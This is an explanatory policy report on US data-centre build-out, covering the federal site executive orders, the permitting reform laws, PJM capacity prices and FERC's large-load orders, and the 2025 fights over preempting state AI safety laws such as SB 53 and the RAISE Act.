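Trump's order revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Biden's order was also meant to get data centres built quickly. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), the Defense and Energy Departments were each to look for at least three federal sites by the end of February and choose developers by the end of June. Agencies were to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, and the data centres were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. The order also called for new categorical exclusions and for agency staff assigned only to AI projects.

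The main difference was that developers who leased these sites would have had to accept conditions. They would have had to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour;
- follow security standards for the site, including for any model weights stored there;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed or run at the site for national security and other serious risks;
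- pay all the costs of the project, including environmental reviews and the transmission lines it needed.

The two secretaries could drop a condition if they thought it conflicted with national security or the public interest. Developers also had to plan to offer spare computing power to startups and either buy some American-made chips or work towards doing so.

The clean power condition was the most demanding. A 150 MW data centre at full load uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. A 600 MW solar farm would generate the same amount if its panels averaged a quarter of their maximum output, but it would produce nothing at night. To match the data centre's use every hour, the developer would also need batteries or a steadier source. Biden's order allowed nuclear and geothermal power, as well as gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, but few developers could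 have had a new nuclear plant running by the end of 2027. The condition would probably have delayed some projects, and Trump's decision to drop it made the federal sites more useful for building quickly. Without it, however, a new data centre could add to emissions or take existing clean power away from other customers.

Dropping the evaluation condition saved developers much less time. The condition required them to cooperate with testers but set no pass mark, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed similar agreements voluntarily. But it would have made testing a term of a lease, which a developer could not abandon as easily as a voluntary agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which did not announce testing agreements until May 2026, would have had to sign one to run a frontier data centre on these sites. Developers could still have avoided the condition by building on private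 land, so it would have been a poor substitute for a general testing law.

The security condition was a more serious loss. A data centre that holds a frontier model's weights is an obvious target for foreign spies, and a landlord can easily add security requirements to a lease. The Action Plan did propose new standards for high-security data centres, but these were for military and intelligence use. Trump's order could have dropped the clean power condition and still kept Biden's security rules.

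Trump's order was broader, however. Most of Biden's measures applied to a few federal sites, while Trump's order also helped qualifying projects on private land and the factories that supply those projects.

The Energy Department moved quickly, selecting four sites on its own land in July 2025 for data centres and new power generation: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department still has to pick developers, agree leases and complete the reviews that federal land requires, and the developers still need power.

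### Was federal permitting the main cause of delay?

The Action Plan claims that environmental permitting and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure at the necessary speed. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, similarly told the House that the permitting process delayed important energy, infrastructure and factory projects "for years", according to the Congressional Record.

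Smith's testimony partly supports this claim. He said the federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine for state and local permits. But he was describing one company's experience with one kind of federal permit, and a developer can sometimes choose a site without wetlands. His figures do not cover NEPA reviews, which many private projects do not need.

Whether faster permits help also depends on what else the developer is waiting for. If it can pursue its approvals at the same time, then

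wait before opening ≈ the longest of the waits for permits, power and equipment.

Suppose state and local permits take nine months, the wetlands permit takes 24 and a grid connection takes 36, all running at the same time. The developer waits 36 months, even if the Corps cuts the wetlands permit to six. If the grid connection takes only 12 months, the same reform cuts the wait from 24 months to 12. The two grid connection times are assumptions, but they show why one reform could shorten the wait for only some projects.

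There is good reason to think that getting power often takes longer than getting permits. The Action Plan says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, and it devotes a section to expanding the grid. It recommends keeping old power plants open, getting more out of existing lines and connecting reliable new sources quickly, measures that would not have been needed if permits were the only serious problem.

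Permitting can still delay the power supply. A long transmission line may cross federal land and several protected rivers, so it can need a full NEPA review even if the data centre it supplies does not. The case for federal permitting reform is stronger for transmission lines than for data centres, because a single line can serve many customers.

Federal permits have much less effect on equipment shortages. The supply of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that a site can use it, depends on how quickly factories can make them. Biden's order told the Energy Department to publish yearly forecasts of transformer supply and demand, and to consider buying transformers itself to give manufacturers the confidence to expand. Trump's order offered financial support and faster permits to companies that build transformer factories. This could help in the long run, but new factories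 take time to build, and the forecasts cost little and could have continued in the meantime.

A president also cannot require a county to rezone farmland. Where residents were determined to stop a data centre, the executive order mainly helped by offering federal land as an alternative.

The administration was right that some federal permits take too long, but the evidence does not show that federal permitting was the main obstacle to most data centres. Wetlands permits and transmission lines were good targets for reform. The rule on small federal loans mattered less because it helped only companies that had obtained federal money.

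### From the SPEED Act to a new law

An executive order cannot change how long opponents have to sue, which court hears the case or how a statute defines a major federal action. Biden's order on data centres also lasted only about six months, so a company planning to spend $2 billion over several years can reasonably worry that the next president will cancel Trump's. Trump's order requires agencies to follow existing law when carrying it out and does not let anyone enforce it in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a late permit.

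Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican who chaired the House Natural Resources Committee, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, introduced the *Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act* (SPEED Act) to reform NEPA for projects in general. It would have narrowed the definition of a major federal action and given opponents 150 days to bring a NEPA claim, according to ENR's *Federal Permitting*. The House text described NEPA as "a purely procedural statute", wording that would have made it harder to argue that the law requires an agency to reject a harmful project.

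The bill would also have reduced what agencies had to study. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* describes limits on considering effects that are speculative, only loosely connected to the project, or separate from it in time or place. An agency reviewing a power line to a data centre might then have left out the pollution from a new gas plant at the other end. This would have made reviews shorter and easier to defend in court. But if each agency studied only its own part of a large development, perhaps none would study the combined effects.

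The most contested part of the bill concerned approvals the government had already given. The original bill limited the administration's power to reverse them, which would have protected developers of every kind of energy from a change of president. A late amendment removed that protection from offshore wind projects, which the Trump administration was threatening to delay or cancel. Several Democrats objected to the amendment. The House passed the bill by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025.

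Much of the SPEED Act's approach became law, though the act itself did not. On 30 September 2026 the leading Republicans and Democrats on the environment and energy committees introduced the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). It combined changes to NEPA with long sections on transmission lines, clean water and endangered species. The two parties had different reasons to support it, since it could speed up gas pipelines as well as wind and solar farms.

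In November the Senate approved the package by 62 votes to 33, passing the 60-vote threshold that had stopped many other bills (Chastain, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*, 2026). Congress used a different House bill, H.R. 2347, to carry the package. The House agreed to the Senate's version by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 202 Republicans in favour (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). Trump signed it two days later. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades.

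The law sets deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews and makes some large computing customers pay for the transmission lines built for them. The version the senators introduced in September would also have let agencies use each other's categorical exclusions and shortened the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. These changes to the grid could help data centres more than faster reviews of the centres themselves.

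According to a memo by Bookbinder (2026), a critic of the bill, the October version would have given opponents of a NEPA decision 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, and sent their lawsuits straight to a federal appeals court. In the worked example of a data centre on federal land, banks may hesitate to lend the other $1.4 billion while a court can still overturn the lease, and the 150-day deadline would reduce that uncertainty to about five months. Bookbinder accepts that 150 days is long enough for people who took part in the review. The deadline is harder on residents who learn about a project only when construction starts.

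He objected mainly to a part of the bill called "project certainty", which he said would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits and make them very hard to enforce. On his reading, the government could not tighten a data centre's permit if the centre's discharges turned out to be more harmful than expected. Attorneys general from 17 states also raised legal concerns about these provisions in a letter to Senate leaders.

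C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a climate and energy group, supported the bill but said the letter raised "hard questions". It argued that the bill would bring investment in clean energy, lower electricity prices and cut carbon emissions from power plants, citing economic modelling it had helped commission. The dispute over offshore wind showed that developers have a good case for protection from a president who wants to cancel a lawful project for political reasons. But that protection does not require permits that officials cannot tighten when they discover new harm.

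The law split groups that usually work together on environmental policy. CBS News reported that unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (Treisman, 2026) reported that it weakened several major environmental and historic preservation laws to speed up both clean and fossil fuel projects. Shortly before the House vote, *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (Camacho, 2026) criticised the bill's provisions on data centres and community input.

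How much faster agencies work will also depend on their staffing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argued that Congress had to authorise and then provide enough money to rebuild the agencies' capacity to review projects. An office with too few biologists or engineers may meet a one-year deadline with a careless review that a court then rejects, and the developer would have to wait while the agency redoes it.

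## Who pays for data centres' power, and who can refuse them?

Supplying a data centre with electricity can raise other customers' bills. The federal and state governments share control over those bills. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates long-distance transmission and the wholesale market, where power plants sell to the companies that supply customers. States set the prices that households and businesses pay, and states and their local governments decide where a data centre can go. In March 2026, seven large technology companies promised the White House that they would pay the full cost of their power. In PJM, the country's largest electricity market, the rules for buying power have made that promise hard to keep.

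### How a data centre raises other people's bills

If a power company recovers the cost of a data centre's new substation or lines through the rates that all its customers pay, existing customers pay for part of an upgrade they did not need.

Data centres can also raise the price of capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. In some regions the grid operator buys capacity in an auction. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays every chosen plant the highest price it accepted. When supply is short, a single new data centre can raise the price for everyone.

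An invented example shows how different the two effects can be. Suppose a region's existing customers need 10,000 MW at peak and pay $1,050 million a year for the grid. A new 500 MW data centre then needs upgrades that cost $105 million a year.

If all customers share all grid costs in proportion to their peak demand, the data centre pays $55 million and the existing customers pay $1,100 million, which is $50 million more than before. If the data centre instead pays for the whole upgrade and its share of the old grid, the existing customers pay $1,000 million, or $50 million less than before. A data centre can lower other customers' grid charges because it helps to pay for lines that already exist. Even if all costs were shared, their charges would fall if the upgrade cost less than $52.5 million a year.

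Now suppose the region has exactly 10,000 MW of plants that offer capacity at $50 per MW per day, and the next 500 MW cost $150. The data centre raises the price for everyone to $150:

extra cost to existing customers = 10,000 MW × $100 × 365 days = $365 million a year.

The data centre's own capacity bill is only about $27 million. Making it pay for all its wires would not solve this problem, because most of the extra money goes to power plants that were already running.

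### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres use roughly 4.5 percent of US electricity, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). Researchers expect them to account for more than 40 percent of the growth in demand over the next five years. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that their share of US electricity use will reach 11.8 percent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

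The laboratory based its estimate on the computing equipment that companies plan to buy. This is probably a better guide than adding up requests to power companies, because a developer may ask for power in several places before it builds in one. But these plans can also change, which helps explain the estimate's wide range.

The growth is also very uneven. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30,000 MW. One Ohio utility expected new customers to nearly triple its peak demand by 2032.

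### What happened to prices in PJM

PJM normally buys capacity at auction three years in advance, based on forecast demand. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, which regulates the state's power companies, investigated these auctions after bills rose sharply. Its report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), gives the following prices.

| Year of supply | Capacity price, per MW per day |
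|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (at a price cap) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (at a price cap) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (at a price cap) |

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported.

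High prices have so far added little generating capacity, although they should encourage companies to build power plants. PJM (2026) announced in July that its latest auction had secured only 525 MW from new plants and improvements to old ones. That left PJM 6,831 MW short of what it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. PJM said it would have to run the grid with smaller reserves, but that this did not necessarily mean blackouts.

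Lahvis and colleagues attribute the slow response to permits, a lack of suitable sites and a worldwide equipment shortage. They also point out that each auction sets a price for only one year, which is a weak basis for investing in a plant that must earn money for decades. If they are right, customers are paying scarcity prices without getting much new supply.

Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, attributed 38 percent of the charges from the July auction to data centres, or $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion. Over the last four auctions, he put their share at 46 percent, or $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for each person in the region. Households will not pay all of it, because businesses also buy power and some suppliers have their own plants or long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

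Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity, so the effect on total bills is smaller. Data centres accounted for 9 percent of PJM's wholesale power costs so far in 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Those costs rose 46 percent, to $56.7 billion. In New Jersey, which buys its power through PJM's markets, average bills rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to capacity prices.

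The market monitor found that speculative forecasts of new data centres had raised capacity prices by 61 percent in the auction for 2027/28, while existing and committed ones had raised them by 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The association, whose members buy a lot of electricity, also claimed in its headline that the forecasts were costing customers $47 billion over three years. That figure looks wrong, because Bowring's later figures imply that $47.2 billion was the entire capacity bill for those three auctions, and that data centres accounted for $23.1 billion of it.

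Customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed if many of the planned data centres never open, though PJM will have been right to start buying early if they do. In November 2026 state ratepayer advocates, who represent customers before regulators, joined the market monitor in asking PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Taking data centres out of the forecast would lower the auction price, but PJM would then need another way to secure power for those that get built.

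Some analysts think the monitor blames data centres too much. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics called its focus on them "largely" a "red herring". In the firm's *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis*, he argues that capacity prices have to rise to the cost of building new plants whenever a region needs them, so other growth in demand would eventually have had the same effect. That may be true in the long run, but it could have taken many years. Data centres brought the increase forward, and customers are paying for it now.

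Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM itself. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, sells data on data centres and power, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because a badly designed auction could make new demand more expensive than it needs to be.

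The evidence that data centres raised capacity prices in PJM is strong, but it does not show that they raise bills everywhere. A region with spare capacity in its power plants and power lines would be closer to the case in the invented example where existing customers save money.

### The Energy Secretary's request

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads, which he defined as customers using more than 20 MW. He used a rarely invoked authority to propose rules to the commission, which could still decide what to adopt. Wright wanted standard procedures and contracts. He also suggested studying data centres together with new power plants, because a plant next to a data centre can reduce the need for new power lines.

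The proposal would have changed a long-standing division of authority between FERC and the states. FERC had set standard rules for connecting power plants to the grid and left connecting customers mostly to the states, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. The national association of state utility regulators warned in April 2026 that federal rules would make it harder for states to adapt and keep power affordable for other customers. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, also advised against federal control and said it could raise retail costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

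Supporters of a national rule could point to the delays. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, says a customer that needs 200 MW or more typically waits at least five years to connect and start operating. A company that builds in several regions also has to learn a different process in each.

### What FERC did

On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, rather than write a national rule. Each operator had 60 days to defend its existing rules for large loads or propose changes, and 30 days to report how it would secure enough power. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the commission as stopping short of what the administration wanted but putting the operators on a "short leash".

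FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, chose separate orders largely because they were faster than a national rule, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms*. American Action Forum estimated that a national rule would have taken two to five years. But the orders do not apply to utilities outside the six regions or to most of Texas, whose own regulator approved a process that same day for reviewing requests of 75 MW or more in batches.

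FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests that PJM define a large load as a new business customer at a single site that needs at least 50 MW and connects to a high-voltage line. This threshold is higher than Wright's, so it would leave more medium-sized customers entirely to the states. Data centres that share a site with a power plant fall under a separate FERC case.

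The commission raised two main concerns about costs. PJM did not publish, in one searchable place, which local grid upgrades it needed for large loads and what they cost. It also had no standard contract making the customer behind a request responsible for the costs, even if the project never went ahead.

FERC can stop one utility's customers from paying for another utility's data centre, but only the state can decide how a utility divides its costs among households, factories and data centres. To do that, the state needs to know which lines the utility built for which customer. Iowa's chief utility regulator said at a meeting with FERC that without this information, "we can't assign the cost to the causer".

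Democrats in Congress had asked for the same thing in November 2025, when the senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its subcommittees urged FERC to require enough transparency to show which large facilities were responsible for upgrades. The request was modest and compatible with rapid building, and it fitted the concerns about household bills that Curtis, a Republican, and Fetterman, a Democrat, had raised at the Senate hearing in May. Congress went further in the permitting law of December 2026, which makes some large computing customers pay for transmission lines built for them. If Democrats control the House from January, as Hashim and colleagues expect, they could do more than make requests to FERC.

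Transparency does not settle who pays. In *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Howland (2026) reports that ratepayer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM failed to address how to divide the cost of upgrades. State rules can't fully settle it either. Kansas requires large customers to make minimum payments towards transmission, but its regulator told FERC that this could not protect residents from the cost of regional lines planned for data centres that are never built. Only a federal rule can deal with costs that cross state borders in this way.

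### PJM's attempts to change its own rules

PJM proposed rules that would let it cut power to large customers, such as data centres, when supply was short if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, saying that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

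The decision left the states' powers intact. But PJM's 13 states and the District of Columbia draw on the same power plants, so one state's strict rules do little to protect its residents if another state welcomes data centres without such rules. The states could agree on common rules, but each has an incentive to attract the investment and let the whole region share the higher prices.

In November PJM proposed reviewing requests from large customers and new power plants in a single one-year study. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators concentrated on flexible use of power, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and publishing costs. A joint study should help PJM match new demand with new supply, but limiting the study to one year does not shorten the time needed to build the lines and plants.

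PJM also planned a special auction to fill its capacity shortage. The idea came from a January 2026 agreement between the White House and a bipartisan group of governors, who wanted technology companies to pay for new power plants. PJM sent the plan to FERC in the summer and said the plan's success depended on states protecting their own retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). If a state let its utilities spread the cost of the new plants across all bills, households would again pay for capacity bought for data centres.

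### Who can refuse a data centre?

Counties can refuse a data centre through their zoning rules, and states can pass laws to restrict or ban construction. FERC's June orders did not change these powers. States still control siting and construction, the terms of retail sales to large customers, and which companies may sell power to those customers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). The White House also exempted laws on data-centre infrastructure from its campaign against state AI laws.

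Local refusals were affecting investors by the summer of 2026. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS reported that opposition was growing across the country, that developers had cancelled some major projects, and that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums. It warned that opposition could make loans for data centres riskier. That could raise borrowing costs even for projects with no local opponents.

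A county that can refuse a data centre still has little control over its residents' electricity bills. PJM's July auction set the same capacity price throughout its territory, so a town in New Jersey that rejects a data centre still pays more for capacity if developers build enough of them in Virginia. By refusing, the town avoids the noise, the generators and the use of its land and water, but its residents depend on their state regulator, PJM and FERC for lower bills.

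Refusals can make the cost problem worse for a time because PJM buys capacity years ahead. If a county turns down a project that was already in the forecast, customers may still have to pay for the capacity bought to serve it. Developers could reduce this risk by getting local approval before a utility adds their projects to its forecast. This would slow forecasting slightly but filter out projects that had little chance of opening.

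### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists what they promised:

- to build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centres;
- to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centres need;
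- to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment provided for them even if they use less than planned;
- to make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies;
- to hire and train people in the communities where they build.

These promises cover both ways a data centre can raise other people's bills. In the invented example, if a company added 500 MW of new plants before its data centre opened, at a cost no higher than the existing offers, the capacity price would stay at $50. The plants need to be new because a company that bought an existing plant's output would leave other customers to find replacement power.

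The pledge is voluntary, and energy experts doubted that it would do much to protect consumers, according to Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’* reported that the White House added 23 governors and 187 utilities and data-centre developers to the pledge in July. Most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. Wider support could still help, because utilities and governors can do more than technology companies to turn the promise into an enforceable rate.

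Bowring said that companies could not keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules. PJM buys capacity for data centres and households in the same auction, so data centres' demand raises the price for both. He proposed that data centres first sign contracts for their own generation. PJM would then hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that could not. This is a convincing solution to the price problem. It would also give builders of new plants a steadier income than one-year prices do, although someone would have to cover the remaining payments if a data centre closed after five years.

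Virginia offers a model for making a promise to pay binding. From January 2027, its largest customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity. A data centre that reserved 500 MW but used only 100 MW would pay for at least 425 MW of transmission and distribution and 300 MW of generation. Other customers could still have to cover the rest, but it would be far less than if the data centre paid only for the capacity it used.

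### How each way of charging affects the speed of building

Capacity charges are small compared with the cost of building a data centre. At PJM's July price, a 150 MW centre that cost $2 billion to build would pay about $17.8 million a year for capacity, or 0.9 percent of that cost. A company in a hurry might pay several times that amount to avoid a year's delay. Rules that only make data centres pay more are therefore unlikely to slow serious projects much, but rules that make them wait for new equipment could slow them a great deal.

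| Rule | Who bears the cost | Likely effect on building |
|---|---|---|
| Share upgrades among all customers | Mostly existing customers | Cheapest for developers, but invites speculative requests and public opposition |
| Charge the data centre for its upgrades | The data centre | Little delay for serious projects; discourages speculative ones |
| Require minimum payments | The data centre, even if it uses less power | Discourages developers from reserving more than they need |
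| Require new generation before connection | The data centre | Slow where turbines and sites are scarce |
| Offer flexible connections | The data centre, which must cut its use at peak times | Fastest where the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year |

Requiring new generation best protects other customers from shortages, but a company that has to wait several years for a gas turbine can't open its data centre until then. As a compromise, it could connect sooner if it agreed to switch to its own generators or reduce its computing when the grid was short of power. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer transmission services of this kind to data centres that share a site with a power plant, and in June 2026 it asked operators to consider them for other large customers.

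Flexible connections generally suit model training better than live services. A company can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, though its expensive chips sit idle in the meantime. A service that people are using is harder to interrupt, unless the company can send their requests to a data centre in another region. Backup generators can keep either running, but diesel generators expose neighbours to fumes, and the state's air permit may limit how many hours they can run.

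## Why did federal attempts to override state AI laws fail in 2025?

Congress twice declined in 2025 to override state AI laws, mainly because the proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Democrats had little to gain by voting for the proposals, and some Republicans feared losing state laws that protected children and performers. In December Trump turned to an executive order, which could pressure states but could not cancel their laws. A year later Congress had still not passed a statute overriding those laws.

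The dispute mattered for frontier safety because state laws were the only binding rules on catastrophic risk for frontier developers. Federal testing was voluntary, and S. 2938 never came to a vote. If Congress had overridden the state laws, a company could have released a model without any legal duty to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident.

### What California and New York require

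California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order. She signed it on the condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

Both laws use the 10^26 threshold and apply their main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and expands access to cloud computing for smaller developers and researchers, according to Axios' *What Trump could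 do next on state AI laws* (2025).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Must describe the developer's approach | Must describe its measures in detail |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Office that receives the reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
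| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires a model to pass a test. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, because it banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also allowed penalties of up to $30 million. The industry lobbied against the bill, and Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and reduced the penalties before she signed it.

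A disclosure law can still constrain a developer, because the state can hold the developer to what it has published. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### The ten-year moratorium

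SB 53 and RAISE were still bills when the House passed its moratorium on 22 May 2025. If the moratorium had become law, states could not have enforced either one until 2035.

Cruz had to rewrite the text for the Senate, whose rules keep most non-budget provisions out of a reconciliation bill. He renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and made compliance a condition of extra money from BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal programme to build broadband networks. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents.

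The governors were a serious problem for Cruz because a simple majority of senators could remove the provision. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they needed only four Republicans to join them. Party leaders also had little reason to keep a provision that might lose them a vote on the budget bill, which later passed 51 to 50 with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie.

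Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, whose state had passed a law against unauthorised copies of performers' voices. On 30 June they proposed a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety, but she withdrew her support that night. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025), she called the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked the states from making theirs.

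Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Cruz voted to remove his own text, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed preemption. Cruz had already given up and, Axios reported, suggested accepting the amendment by voice vote, but Blackburn insisted on a recorded one. Senators who favored preemption had no reason to go on record for a provision that was about to lose. Cruz said the five-year compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Nobody can check that, but it is plausible because he needed only a bare majority.

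### How much broadband money was at risk?

Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about what a state would lose by regulating AI. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new AI infrastructure money. Cantwell said the Commerce Department could also take back BEAD money it had already promised. The Senate Commerce Committee's news release on her amendment, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, describes $42 billion as being held "hostage".

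A simple calculation shows how much depended on this. BEAD money goes to 56 states and territories. If Congress had divided both sums equally, each would have received

- $500 million ÷ 56 ≈ $9 million in new money;
- $42.45 billion ÷ 56 ≈ $758 million from the original programme.

A state could regulate AI by giving up about $9 million on Cruz's account, but might have lost more than 80 times as much on Cantwell's.

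Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reads the final drafts as putting BEAD money at risk only in states that accepted some of the $500 million (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). On that reading, Cruz was right that a state could avoid the condition by refusing the new money, but Cantwell also had reason to worry, because a state that accepted it might have put its original grant at risk too.

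Under either reading, the provision was not a good way to override state laws, because California could have turned down its share of the money and still passed SB 53. Bullock quotes two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued at the time that rich progressive states could do without the money, while small conservative states with large rural populations needed it. The pressure would have been greatest on the states that Republicans represented.

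### Sacks and Anthropic

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In October Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay about his fears of AI. Sacks responded on X by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit its own interests. He said the company was spreading fear to get its way and was mainly to blame for a wave of state laws that hurt startups.

Amodei replied that Anthropic would prefer a federal standard, and that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good answer about startups, because smaller developers have only some basic duties under SB 53, and only if they train a model above the compute threshold, which few startups could afford. The accusation is more plausible when Anthropic is compared with other large developers. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law makes its rivals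 do the same, though such a law can also be good for the public.

The quarrel mattered because Sacks was helping to write policy. A draft executive order that leaked in November attributed state laws to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" and criticised SB 53. The White House removed both passages before Trump signed the order.

### The defence bill

On 18 November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Sacks and Scalise were already pressing for preemption in the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg Government reported that they wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California. New York's RAISE Act was then awaiting Governor Hochul's decision.

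The defence bill was in some ways a harder route than the budget because it needed Democratic votes to pass the Senate. According to Axios, the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules. It offered Democrats less than Cruz's summer version, which had included funding.

Republicans were divided too. Trump backed the proposal, but well-known figures in his movement opposed it, as did Republican state legislators and attorneys general. Joe Allen, an ally of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, warned against handing control of AI to technology companies and "an ineffective Congress". On 25 November a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress, arguing that AI posed serious risks, especially to children, and that states needed to be free to use existing laws and write new ones (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan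 Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

Scalise conceded on 2 December, telling reporters that Republicans were "still looking at other places" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in* (2025). Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

### What Executive Order 14365 tried to do

The order, in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states.

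| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
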